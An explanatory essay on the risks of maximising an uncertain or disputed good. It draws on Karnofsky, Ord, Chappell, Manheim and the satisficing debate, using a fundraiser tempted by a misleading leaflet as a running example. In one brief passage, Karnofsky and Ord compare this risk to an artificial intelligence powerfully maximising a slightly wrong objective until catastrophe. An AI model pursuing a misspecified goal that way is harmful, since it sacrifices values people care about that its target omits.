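# The dangers of maximising the good when values are uncertain or disputed

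## What maximising the good means and why the target is disputed

Maximising the good means choosing the available action with the best results. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick built moral theories around this idea in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Critics have long objected that a person who pursues good results without limit could end up deceiving others, or ruining their own life, to increase the total good. Another difficulty is that people who want to maximise the good disagree about what it is.

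Suppose a fundraiser for a charity that hands out mosquito nets can print one of two leaflets. An honest leaflet would raise enough money to save ten lives. A leaflet that understates the cost of saving a life would raise enough to save fifteen, and the donors would probably never find out. Whether the fundraiser should print the second leaflet depends partly on whether anything besides results can make an act wrong, and partly on whether lives saved are the right results to count.

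### The main terms

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. A consequentialist can object to the misleading leaflet only because of its effects, such as donors feeling cheated and no longer giving. The view doesn't specify the target, which is the quantity a person is trying to make as large as possible (sometimes called the "maximand"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory, on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is still consequentialist because it judges acts only by their consequences.

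Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that judges outcomes by total wellbeing. A utilitarian fundraiser would compare the leaflets by the wellbeing each one adds, counting donors and villagers alike. The same entry lists eleven claims that make up the classic form of the theory, including that pleasure is the only good and that only the best available act is right. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can give up one and keep others. Scalar consequentialists, for example, rank acts as better or worse without giving the best one special status.

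People rarely know exactly how their choices will turn out, so maximisers usually work with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill them, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a perfect cure 100 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, against 90 for A. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would work better.

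The same calculation applies to the leaflets. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a journalist exposes the misleading one, and exposure would leave the charity able to save only two lives, the leaflet saves 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4 lives in expectation, which is more than ten. If the chance of exposure is 40 per cent, the figure drops to 9.8. Whether the calculation favours deceiving donors can therefore depend entirely on the fundraiser's own guess about the chance of getting caught.

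This arithmetic also depends on an assumption about risk. On the usual consequentialist view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry describes it, a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome is half as good as the outcome itself. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who cares only about total welfare could give an outcome with twice the welfare less than twice the weight, and so be cautious about gambles.

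Most people would judge the leaflet without doing these calculations. They would apply common-sense limits, which combine the widely shared moral rules against lying, stealing, breaking promises and harming innocents with the permission to live one's own life. A fundraiser uses that permission by going home at six when there are still donors to ring. Philosophers who reject consequentialism often treat some of the rules as side constraints, prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. Robert Nozick defended constraints under that name in 1974, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*.

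According to Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids that act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable. A constraint against lying would therefore forbid the fundraiser from telling one lie to stop two colleagues from each telling an equally bad one. Constraints differ in strength. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with views on which a constraint can give way, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe.

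Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral theory or value is correct, not doubt about facts. A fundraiser who was certain that the misleading leaflet would save five more lives, and that nobody would discover it, might still not know whether lying for that purpose was wrong. More research on malaria or donors would not settle the question. Some philosophers extend expected value to moral uncertainty, though they disagree about how.

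### A standard for acts and a method for choosing them

An obvious objection to maximising is that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act, for everyone, for all time. Most consequentialists reply that their theory does not require this. They distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The criterion is the standard that makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when choosing, and the procedure is the method a person uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the criterion to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers do not calculate forces before each shot. Similarly, total return is what makes an investment good, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund rather than trying to pick winners. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all said much the same about utilitarianism.

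The distinction separates consequentialism from naive maximising, which is acting on one's own rough calculation of consequences without allowing for error or bias. A fundraiser could believe that only results determine which leaflet is right and still follow a flat rule against misleading donors, reasoning that people who want to print a misleading leaflet are poor judges of the odds of exposure. The distinction does not settle which results to aim for. Consequentialists judge a decision procedure by its results, so two who count different results may favour different procedures.

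### What counts as good

Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. He therefore accepted that push-pin, a trivial game of his day, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill tried to avoid this by ranking some kinds of pleasure above others, according to the preferences of people who have experienced both. Critics replied that Mill's version was incoherent or no longer hedonism.

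Nozick's experience machine raises a different problem. People on the machine believe they are seeing friends or winning Nobel prizes, and they enjoy it as much as if it were really happening. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would be irrational. When PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy, asked professional philosophers in 2020 whether they would enter, 77 per cent answered or leaned towards no and 13 per cent yes, according to its *Survey Results*. Some hedonists reply that pleasure includes being pleased that something is so, as a mother is pleased that her daughter got good grades, and that the machine cannot provide this pleasure because the grades are not real.

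Other utilitarians define the good as the satisfaction of preferences, so someone who wants real friends gains nothing from imaginary ones. But people sometimes want things by mistake, such as a glass of acid they believe is beer, and some people want to do terrible things. Counting only informed preferences excludes the mistaken ones. It may not exclude cruel ones unless the theorist decides in advance which preferences are for good things, and then that decision, rather than people's preferences, determines what is good.

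Many consequentialists therefore accept several goods, adding freedom, knowledge, friendship or achievement to happiness. Philosophers in general lean the same way. In the 2020 survey, 53 per cent favoured an "objective list" account of wellbeing, compared with 19 per cent for satisfied desires and 13 per cent for hedonism. An objective list account holds that some things are good for a person whether or not they please or satisfy anyone. A list covers more of what people care about, but a maximiser who uses one needs a rate for trading one item against another, and some consequentialists think no such rate exists for certain pairs.

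The fundraiser's calculation depends on which list of goods is used. If false belief is bad in itself, every deceived donor counts against the misleading leaflet, even if none of them learns the truth, whereas if happiness alone is good, an undiscovered lie that makes nobody less happy does no harm.

### Whose good counts, and how to add it up

Even if everyone agreed that happiness is the good to maximise, they could still disagree about which beings can have it. Traditional consequentialists count happiness equally whether it belongs to a friend or a stranger, and whether it comes today or next year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the happiness of dogs, if dogs can have it. When PhilPapers asked which groups have some conscious members, 89 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards including cats, 65 per cent fish, 35 per cent flies and 24 per cent worms. Since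 insects vastly outnumber people, a maximiser who counts flies may rank causes quite differently from one who stops at fish, and would need to reconsider the fundraiser's nets if they carry insecticide.

Maximising total wellbeing and maximising average wellbeing can favour different policies when a policy affects how many people will exist. Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand out free contraceptives. With them, the next generation will be ten people, each with a wellbeing of 8. Without them, it will be twenty people, more crowded, each with a wellbeing of 5. The total is 80 with contraceptives and 100 without, so a utilitarian who counts the total must prefer the crowded outcome, which many utilitarians find implausible. A utilitarian who counts the average must prefer the smaller generation.

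Critics object to average views because killing the worst-off people would raise the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this objection, since such killing would put everyone else in danger of being next. Counting only suffering also favours the contraceptives, but it seems to imply that a government should painlessly kill everyone it can, since the dead feel no pain. Prioritarians would not simply add up the scores, because they give extra weight to people who are worse off.

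### Whether anyone can measure it

An observer can learn which of two things a person prefers by watching what that person chooses. But if Jones wants a road built and Smith wants it stopped, their choices do not reveal whose preference is stronger. A maximiser has to know this, because the total good depends on it. Philosophers have proposed many solutions, but each has its critics. Hedonists face the same difficulty in comparing different people's pleasures.

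Long-run effects are even harder to judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speed limit. A low limit prevents early deaths but uses up hours that people could have spent on something better, and nobody can tell, before or afterwards, exactly whom it helped or what its effects will be over centuries. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness. Consequentialists reply that our ignorance has limits. A man who tortures and kills his children might conceivably be stopping one of them from becoming a mass murderer, but the children were at least as likely to do great things, and far more likely to lead ordinary happy lives. This reply is convincing for an act that is so plainly bad, but less so for a choice between two charities, where the visible difference may be modest and the unseen effects could be much larger.

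Decision theory doesn't settle what to maximise either. Its theorems show that if a person's permissible choices meet certain consistency conditions, then numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected value. The theorems don't specify what the numbers ought to measure, so even someone devoted to Texan goats could meet every condition.

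### Disagreement among philosophers and effective altruists

The PhilPapers survey also asked about normative ethics, offering consequentialism and its two main rivals, deontology and virtue ethics. Respondents could endorse more than one option, and 1,741 answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes deontologists as disagreeing with consequentialists about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, while virtue theories assess what kind of person one should be.

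| View | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

The remaining third or so endorsed a combination or gave some other answer. These figures are rough, since only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey and the sample leaned heavily towards people who publish in English. Although a survey cannot establish which theory is true, these results make it hard to present any one theory as the settled view of the experts. Consequentialists also disagree among themselves. Only 22 per cent of respondents said that one ought to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, so a fair number of those who lean towards consequentialism must not have endorsed doing so.

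Much of the recent argument about maximising took place within effective altruism, a movement named around 2011 to 2012 that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good. Its members compare causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and support those that rank highest. Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, distinguishes it from utilitarianism, a moral theory meant to govern every decision a person makes. On Sebo's reading, effective altruism is a practical project that people can take up as much or as little as they like, and it seeks the most good without violating rights or asking for excessive self-sacrifice. Some members disagree and treat it as a moral theory as well. Peter Singer is both a utilitarian and an effective altruist, while William MacAskill and Toby Ord, whom many credit as founders of the movement, argue that people should account for moral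 uncertainty in their decisions. Even a practical project needs a target if it aims at the most good, because a member who gives away a tenth of their income still has to decide whether to buy mosquito nets, help caged hens or benefit people not yet born.

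## The case for limiting the pursuit of a single good

People who are unsure what the good is can still pick their best guess and maximise that. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, argued that this is dangerous. ("EA" stands for effective altruism.) Holden Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. He had previously thought that critics should concentrate on how effective altruists behaved, because nobody could sensibly object to doing as much good as possible. By September 2022 he had changed his mind. His argument runs as follows:

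1. To maximise something is to put everything else aside for its sake.
2. That is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing.
3. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, which they cannot define or reliably measure, and they disagree widely about what it is.
4. They therefore need pluralism (giving weight to several values at once) and moderation. They have to bring these in from outside, because the instruction to do the most good does not supply them.

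Suppose the fundraiser from the previous section counts only lives saved, and so ignores the donors' interest in not being deceived. If that interest matters, the misleading leaflet does harm that the fundraiser hasn't counted.

Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the essay, rejected the first step. He argued that only someone certain that nothing else matters would put everything else aside, and that anyone less certain should give the other things some weight and maximise the result. For example, if 600 donors will read the misleading leaflet, and the fundraiser counts each deceived donor as a loss of one hundredth of a life, the leaflet is worth 15 − 6 = 9 lives, less than the ten lives the honest one is worth. Guthmann's reply works for values that the fundraiser has thought of and weighed roughly correctly. But if they count each deceived donor as a loss of one thousandth of a life, the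 misleading leaflet is worth 14.4 lives, and they will choose it. If they never think of deception as a harm, they will give it no weight.

### The harms Karnofsky predicted

Karnofsky described what effective altruism would be like if its members fully embraced its core ideas. Members with conflicting goals would treat one another as enemies, and some would lie or break promises whenever they judged it useful. People who based every action on a single goal would also risk being bad friends, bad partners and narrow thinkers. They might refuse to help a friend at an inconvenient time, or take no interest in subjects unrelated to their work. People rely on many rough rules to treat each other well, and Karnofsky doubted that any combination of a goal and a method of calculation could reliably reproduce them all.

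A friend might ask the fundraiser for help moving house on a Saturday. The fundraiser could spend those hours ringing donors instead, and might raise enough money for fifty nets. The nets would outweigh the favour, and the same reasoning would rule out the next favour the friend asks for. Each comparison might look sound by itself, but the fundraiser would end up without friends. A maximiser could try to include the value of the friendship, but few people could say how much one Saturday's help contributes to it.

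In 2022 Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided these pitfalls, in that the problems seemed no more common among them than in similar communities. He credited the members rather than the ideas, since most were reasonable people with a mixture of values who behaved less single-mindedly than they wrote. A typical member took a job at an organisation with an unusually worthwhile mission, gave away an unusual amount, perhaps stopped eating meat, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. Karnofsky worried that this protection was fragile, since a growing movement might attract people who lacked the same restraint. He also noticed that people in some circles seemed to show off their lack of moderation. One commenter replied that visible sacrifice is useful evidence of sincerity, particularly when people can get money by pretending to share the movement's values.

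By March 2023, four months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, Karnofsky was less reassured. He said he would keep most of the essay but rewrite the part about avoiding the pitfalls. He was not sure how to reduce the danger, but one possibility was for the community to get better at identifying people likely to do harm and warning others about them. He also hoped to write a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism", since he did not think effective altruists would change their values just because he asked.

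### How spreading a goal can damage it

One reply to Karnofsky is that these harms come from maximising badly. Whatever the goal, people usually do better by being trustworthy and keeping their options open, so a competent maximiser would do both. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made a version of this reply, and preferred to stress the practical reasons for cooperating rather than cast doubt on the goal. Karnofsky agreed that the harms would probably be bad for most plausible goals. But he doubted that anyone could make the practical case well enough to convince nearly everyone, and he thought that an unconvinced minority could do a great deal of damage.

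In an appendix, Karnofsky addressed a sharper version of the objection, which holds that anyone properly maximising the right target would avoid harms that set it back, so maximising is not to blame for them, and that harms that do not set it back may not be harms at all. He replied that honesty is good partly because it is useful and partly in itself, so he would be uncomfortable with an argument for dishonesty even if he could find no mistake in it. In effect, he was saying that the usual targets leave something out.

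He also pointed out that promoting a correct goal can make it harder to achieve. Imagine a head teacher who cares only about how much pupils learn, and who tells the staff to maximise learning above everything else. Some teachers drop sport and music, several pupils come to hate school, and everyone learns less than before. A perfect teacher would have foreseen this and kept the music lessons, but the head has to work with the actual staff. The head can consistently believe that learning is all that matters and that it was a mistake to say so.

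A consequentialist can accept this second reply without changing their view, since telling people to maximise is itself an act with consequences. For the same reason, the reply is an argument about what to teach a large and varied group. It doesn't give a maximiser who correctly foresees the consequences and keeps the goal private any reason to hold back. Only Karnofsky's first reply, that honesty matters in itself, gives such a person a reason, and it depends on a claim about value that a strict utilitarian would reject.

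### One life, 99 lives or 100

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, Toby Ord gave a version of the argument that relies less on how people misbehave. He imagined a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. On the traditional maximising view, saving 100 is right and saving either 99 or one is wrong. Ord thinks this draws attention to the wrong gap, because going from one to 99 saves 98 more people, while going from 99 to 100 saves only one more. If he had to give a single instruction, it would be to avoid the option that saves only one.

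Ord prefers scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts without requiring the best one. He reads Bentham and Mill as early examples, since neither tended to say that only the best act is acceptable. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, reviews the arguments for the view. One is that consequentialists place acts on a continuous scale of value, and nothing in the scale marks where right stops and wrong begins. Putting the boundary just below the very best act seems especially odd, since losing a penny in Utopia would then be wrong. Another argument, from Alastair Norcross, is that consequentialists should prefer Joe giving an extra $500 to Jane giving an extra $499, even if the extra money would move Jane from acting wrongly to acting rightly. It is hard to see what purpose the boundary serves if it makes no difference to what anyone should prefer.

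Critics object that ranking actions from better to worse does not tell people what they must do. Michael Slote, who first developed the scalar view, raised this worry and answered that a ranking gives plenty of guidance to anyone who wants to do better. It gives none to a person who wants to do only the minimum, but Slote's defenders can say that the fault lies with that person. Chappell suspects that the critics want a standard of minimal decency, below which someone deserves blame, and agrees that a purely scalar view does not provide one.

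The scalar view does not by itself give anyone a reason to stop at 99, since saving 100 lives is still better by one life. It removes the obligation to save the last life and shows how little is lost by not saving it. Stopping is the better choice only if saving the last life would damage something else, and Ord argues that it often will.

### Why the last gains can cost the most

Ord asks us to imagine gradually increasing how hard someone optimises for happiness, from not at all to completely. Happiness rises quickly at first, because the person takes the best opportunities, then levels off as those run out. Other things they care about may also improve early on, but can fall steeply towards the end, when the person accepts any sacrifice for a slight gain in happiness. For example, someone who takes up running becomes fitter and happier, and may enjoy having a project. If they then care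 only about their times, they may give up their career and relationships to run a few seconds faster. Similarly, a hospital target for waiting times can do some good until staff start to sacrifice the quality of care to meet it.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let x be how hard a person optimises for happiness, from 0 to 1, and let the happiness they produce be 2x − x², which rises quickly and then flattens. Suppose they have left another value, such as freedom, out of their target and destroy x⁸ of it, a loss that is tiny for most of the range and then grows very fast. Total value is therefore 2x − x² − x⁸.

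| Effort (x) | Happiness | Loss of the omitted value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The total is highest at about x = 0.69. Raising x from 0.7 to 1 adds only 0.09 to happiness but destroys 0.94 of the omitted value. Someone who measured only happiness would see a small improvement at every step and no warning of the loss.

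Karnofsky and Ord compare the danger of maximising the good to the worry that an artificial intelligence powerfully maximising a slightly wrong objective could cause a catastrophe. Ord says such a system might seem to improve everything until it optimised completely.

The result depends on the assumption that losses are small at first and steep at the end. Other assumptions give different answers, even with the same formula for happiness:

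| What happens to the omitted value | Best effort | Total at best effort | Total at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by x⁸ | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Falls by x⁸, but matters a hundredth as much | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Falls steadily, by x/2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Rises steadily, by x/2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If the omitted value falls steadily as the target is pursued, full effort is a mild mistake rather than a disaster. If the omitted value hardly matters, full effort does little harm. If it rises with the target, holding back reduces both. Suppose a charity aims only to prevent malaria and has forgotten about education. Children who do not catch malaria miss less school, so the charity also improves education, and easing off would reduce that benefit. Ord's argument is therefore strongest where pursuing a target to the extreme conflicts with other values, and applying it requires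 evidence of that conflict in each case.

A list of options ordered by gain for effort could contain a harmful one anywhere. Ord explains that the harmful options come last because people start with the largest gains and work down, so the final items bring very little and may do great damage elsewhere. But the misleading leaflet saves fifteen lives instead of ten, a large gain, so a fundraiser who looked only at lives would choose it early. Most people would leave it until last, or never reach it, because they already care about honesty. The curve describes someone whose scruples still influence the order of the list. It is less reassuring about someone without scruples, who could do serious harm long before reaching the last few per cent.

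Ord advises aiming for excellence rather than perfection. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, suggested replacing "doing the most good" with doing most of the good that you can. Neither suggestion specifies where to stop, and people cannot work it out from the curve because they do not know what they have omitted. Stopping too early also loses value. In the first table, someone who stops at 0.3 does slightly worse than someone who continues to 0.9. Ord wants people to keep looking for ways to do ten times as much good, and to worry less about the final percentage point.

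A person certain that happiness is the only good has no other values to protect. Ord thinks they should still stop short of maximising happiness, because they have to work with people who care about other things, and pursuing the last gains at those people's expense would be uncooperative.

### Whether the damage had already happened

Karnofsky believed that effective altruists had mostly escaped the dangers of maximising. Two weeks after his essay, David Manheim (2022) agreed in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* that they had avoided the most extreme problems, but argued that a maximising outlook was already causing substantial damage.

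Manheim also denied that effective altruism requires maximising. MacAskill defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given amount of resources, and then using the findings to try to improve the world. Manheim pointed out that only the research half of this definition mentions maximising, and that its account of the good is tentative. The practical half involves trying to improve the world, which people can do without finding the single best way.

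Most of the damage Manheim described was undramatic. Members steered one another towards a few careers that suit very few people and often go to those with elite credentials. People who gave a little money, or worked on a problem outside the favoured list, could feel they did not belong, which kept the movement small. Concentrating on a few jobs also left gaps elsewhere. Manheim thought some people who chose high-paying jobs in 2014 to donate their salaries would otherwise by now have been professors in fields where the movement needed them. Funders also held money back in the hope of finding something better, while GiveWell, which recommends charities, was short of donations for programmes it rated eight times as effective as giving cash to poor households.

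He wanted effective altruism to become more like exercise. Most people in rich countries accept that exercise is worthwhile, some take it very seriously, and nobody thinks a weekly game of basketball is a waste of time just because the players will never turn professional.

Manheim gave examples of these problems but did not try to measure how common they were, so his post makes the damage plausible without establishing its size. One reader replied that crowding into the wrong careers is a failure to maximise, because a movement that allocated its members well would spread them out. The same reader argued that the best opportunities are far better than the very good ones, so funding one charity in the 99th percentile probably does more good than funding two in the 90th. If so, the returns to searching harder do not flatten out as they do in Ord's example, and stopping early could forfeit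 most of the benefit. Manheim answered that the search also has costs. He thought spending 1 per cent of the movement's donations on finding new causes was obviously worthwhile and 10 per cent was defensible, but 50 per cent was not.

Arden Koehler, who worked at 80,000 Hours, disputed Karnofsky's view that effective altruists must constantly struggle to stay moderate. Koehler thought that most of the pressure on them was towards moderation. People want to be liked, and most grew up with common-sense morality and want an ordinary family life. They also fear being badly wrong in an unusual way, which feels less excusable than being wrong along with everyone else, and a movement that hopes to attract newcomers has reason not to look strange. Koehler found fewer and weaker pressures towards extremism, such as wanting to seem "hardcore" and the movement's tendency to attract people who follow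 arguments wherever they lead. On this view, effective altruists who tried to correct for extremism might lose what was valuable about maximising.

Koehler may well be right about the average member, but Karnofsky was worried about a minority. A few people with little desire for an ordinary life could do serious harm even if everyone else were strongly inclined towards moderation. That inclination may also vary from place to place. Michel Justen, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, observed that someone who moves to a city where most effective altruists work on the same cause can win approval by maximising and will find it hard to dissent. None of them had data on how strong these pressures were, so the disagreement rests on their impressions of the people they knew.

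Koehler also suggested that doubt about the good might protect the movement. People who do not know what they should be maximising have a reason to diversify their efforts, to look for actions that seem good on many views, and to stay on good terms with those who disagree. Karnofsky had treated the same confusion as the main source of danger. Which of them is right depends on whether people act on their doubts, since admitting uncertainty about utilitarianism offers no protection if someone still does whatever it recommends.

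### Aiming for good enough

Philosophers had already developed a form of consequentialism that allows people to choose less than the best option. Slote introduced it in 1984, taking from economics the idea of satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough. A satisficing consequentialist sets a threshold and counts any act with results above it as right. If the threshold is 90 lives, saving 99 and saving 100 are both right, and saving one is wrong. Unlike a scalar consequentialist, a satisficer still classes acts as right or wrong, but requires less of a right act than a maximiser does.

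Satisficing leaves people some freedom in how they live, and it also gives an answer where maximising has none. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined a machine that will produce any amount of wellbeing you ask for and then destroy itself. Whatever number you enter, you could have entered a larger one, so no choice is the best. A maximiser must therefore judge every choice wrong, while a satisficer can enter a very large number and accept the result as good enough.

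The main objection to satisficing is that it allows people to do less good for no reason. Chappell describes an example from Tim Mulgan in which Achilles can lift any number of people out of poverty by magic, without sacrificing anything. He chooses to help only some of the poor and says that the result is good enough. Almost everyone would think this wrong, since helping the rest would have been just as easy.

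*Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) formulates several versions of the theory and argues that every one allows people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose that a shipment of medicine is about to save 100 people, and that the threshold for a good enough outcome is 90 people saved. A bystander spoils part of the shipment, so that it saves only 95. On a simple satisficing view, the bystander has done nothing wrong because the result is still above the threshold, even though five more people die.

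Satisficers have mostly responded by requiring a good reason for doing less than the best, usually the personal sacrifice that doing more would involve. Achilles and the bystander have no such reason. Bradley argued that the attempts he examined to build personal sacrifice into the theory failed, but others have tried since. In Chappell's version, people must do as much good as they can without taking on an undue burden. The fundraiser may go home at six because staying would be a real sacrifice. While at work, though, they may not ring a less promising donor when ringing a more promising one takes no more effort. Chappell sets the limit at the effort a person would have to be willing to make to count as adequately concerned about others. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, agrees that this avoids the obvious objections but argues that the revised theory is open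 to a different one.

A more serious difficulty is that satisficing could permit killing. Most people think they may decline to save a stranger's life if it would cost them thousands of dollars. But consequentialists do not distinguish fundamentally between killing and letting die, so a satisficer who grants this permission seems committed to letting people kill a stranger to gain the same amount. Chappell replies that a killer is usually vividly aware of the victim, while someone who doesn't donate is barely aware of the people a donation would help. Ignoring a need you are vividly aware of shows less concern for others, and so deserves more blame. This explains why most killings are worse than most failures to donate, but it makes the difference depend on what the person notices. Critics of Chappell's approach argue that it would still condone murder in many cases.

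These problems arise because satisficing lowers the amount of good people must do but does not restrict how they may do it. Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, treats the lack of such restrictions as one of the two main objections to maximising, and lowering the threshold does not remove this objection. If saving ten lives is good enough, and both leaflets would achieve that, the fundraiser no longer has to print the misleading one but is still allowed to.

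The Achilles example does not undermine Ord's advice to ease off. Achilles could help more people without sacrificing anything, whereas Ord's runner eases off because training so hard is harming the rest of their life. But this means the runner is choosing the better life overall, as would a maximiser with a complete list of values. The case for stopping early therefore rests on the suspicion that nobody has such a list.

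Chappell argues that consequentialists can accept the maximising, satisficing and scalar views together, because the three views concern different questions. The best act is the one a person has most reason to do, a person deserves blame for acting below the satisficing threshold, and the scale measures how much better one act is than another. A fundraiser who accepted this could stop at good enough without guilt, but would still regard the maximum as the ideal. Karnofsky's concern was that they might have the wrong ideal, in which case trying hard to reach it could do more harm than falling short.

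## The case for keeping the goal but deciding by rules

Chappell replies to Karnofsky that the harms come from maximising badly, so the fault is in the method rather than the goal. Utilitarians have made this defence since the nineteenth century.

### From Mill to Railton

The philosopher F. H. Bradley complained in 1876 that utilitarians would have to weigh the general good before every act. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, finds the most forceful reply in John Austin, who wrote decades earlier that no sound utilitarian had ever wanted a lover to kiss his mistress with the common good in mind.

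Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanack, a book of astronomical tables that spares sailors from doing the calculations at sea. People have had the whole of history to learn what lying and stealing tend to lead to, so they don't need to work it out again each time. Sidgwick added that the goal that makes acts right need not be the goal people consciously aim at.

R. M. Hare turned this into a theory of two levels in 1981. In daily life people follow simple principles they have learned. In calmer moments they can ask which principles are worth teaching and what to do when two conflict. Only a being with unlimited knowledge and no bias, whom Hare called the archangel, could do without the simple principles.

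Peter Railton extended the idea to motives in 1984. In his example, Juan travels to see his wife when she is unhappy because he loves her, although the fare could go to charity. Railton argued that Juan can still be a consequentialist, provided he would change how he lives if he came to believe it did more harm than good.

Pettit goes further and argues that some goods exist only when people don't calculate. Someone who helps a friend move house only after working out whether helping would benefit the world has not acted as a friend. If friendship is one of the goods to promote, a person who makes this calculation before every favour is destroying part of what they are trying to increase.

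### An archer in the wind

Chappell's *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022) set out the modern version of the argument on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He imagines an archer shooting on a windy day. A naive archer points straight at the target and misses. A better archer aims to the side, which looks like a mistake to anyone who has forgotten the wind. A master does this without thinking. The wind gives none of them a reason to stop trying to hit the target.

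In the same way, Chappell argues, maximising expected value does not mean acting on whatever number a rough calculation produces. A prudent utilitarian knows that such calculations tend to go wrong and corrects for it, mostly by following rules with a good record. He takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie six reasons for not calculating case by case:

1. People usually lack the time and energy.
2. Even when they have both, they usually lack the information.
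3. Their own interests and affections distort their judgement.
4. They may work out the right choice and then be too weak-willed to make it.
5. Other people may treat a justified exception as a precedent for acts that only look similar.
6. A morality that demands too much achieves nothing, because nobody comes close to living by it.

Several of these apply to the misleading leaflet. A fundraiser who wants the campaign to succeed could easily put the chance of exposure at 20 per cent when it is really 40, which is enough to reverse the answer. They may also forget that a colleague who hears about the leaflet might write a worse one. Chappell adds that, since a competent utilitarian could save many lives, anyone who puts others off utilitarianism by giving it a bad name may do great harm.

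The analogy is weaker in one respect. An archer sees where each arrow lands and can learn how far to correct. People who try to improve the world often never find out what their actions led to, so they have to rely on what history shows about similar acts. That record is fairly clear for murder and fraud, but it helps less with a new kind of choice, where nobody knows which way to correct.

### Judging rules and characters by their results

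Ord gave 80,000 Hours an example of how aiming directly at a goal can defeat it. Someone who wants to be happy wonders which breakfast cereal would please them most, then whether they would enjoy it more if they chewed more slowly. They will probably end up less happy than a person who just eats breakfast. Calculating what would benefit everyone also leaves room for bias. A visitor might decide that a friend's possession would create more happiness in the visitor's own house, and take it.

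Ord prefers global consequentialism, which applies one standard to everything. The best act, rule, motive, character or voting system is the one with the best results compared with others of its kind. If people would create more happiness by deciding as followers of Immanuel Kant do, acting only on principles they could will everyone to adopt, a utilitarian should decide that way too. Ord hopes the theory can capture what is best in deontology and virtue ethics, since it has a place for good rules and good character. He admits that philosophers in those traditions have not accepted this account. They think that good rules and virtues rest on something besides results.

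If acts and characters are judged separately, a person with the right character can still act wrongly. Suppose that the best character for a fundraiser is a thoroughly honest one, but that on a rare occasion a lie would do more good. An honest fundraiser would tell the truth, so global consequentialism implies that they would have the right character but do the wrong act. Derek Parfit called such cases blameless wrongdoing. The fundraiser cannot easily avoid such cases by lying only when it is best, because a person who regularly looks for exceptions no longer has the honest character that produced the good results.

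Character may matter most for people with large ambitions. Ord suggests thinking of it as a number, usually between −1 and 1, that multiplies the rest of a person's impact. Founders of successful companies can have a thousand times as much money to give away as other founders, and can do a thousand times as much damage if that number is negative.

### Why a favourable calculation is a warning

Chappell claims that when a rough calculation favours violating someone's rights, the calculation is probably wrong. This can be true even for people who calculate well. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 violations of a moral rule does more good than harm, and that people misjudge 5 per cent of the beneficial violations and 5 per cent of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 possible violations, they would correctly approve 95 of the 100 beneficial ones, but they would also approve 4,995 of the 99,900 harmful ones.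 Only 95 of the 5,090 violations they approve, or about 2 per cent, would be beneficial.

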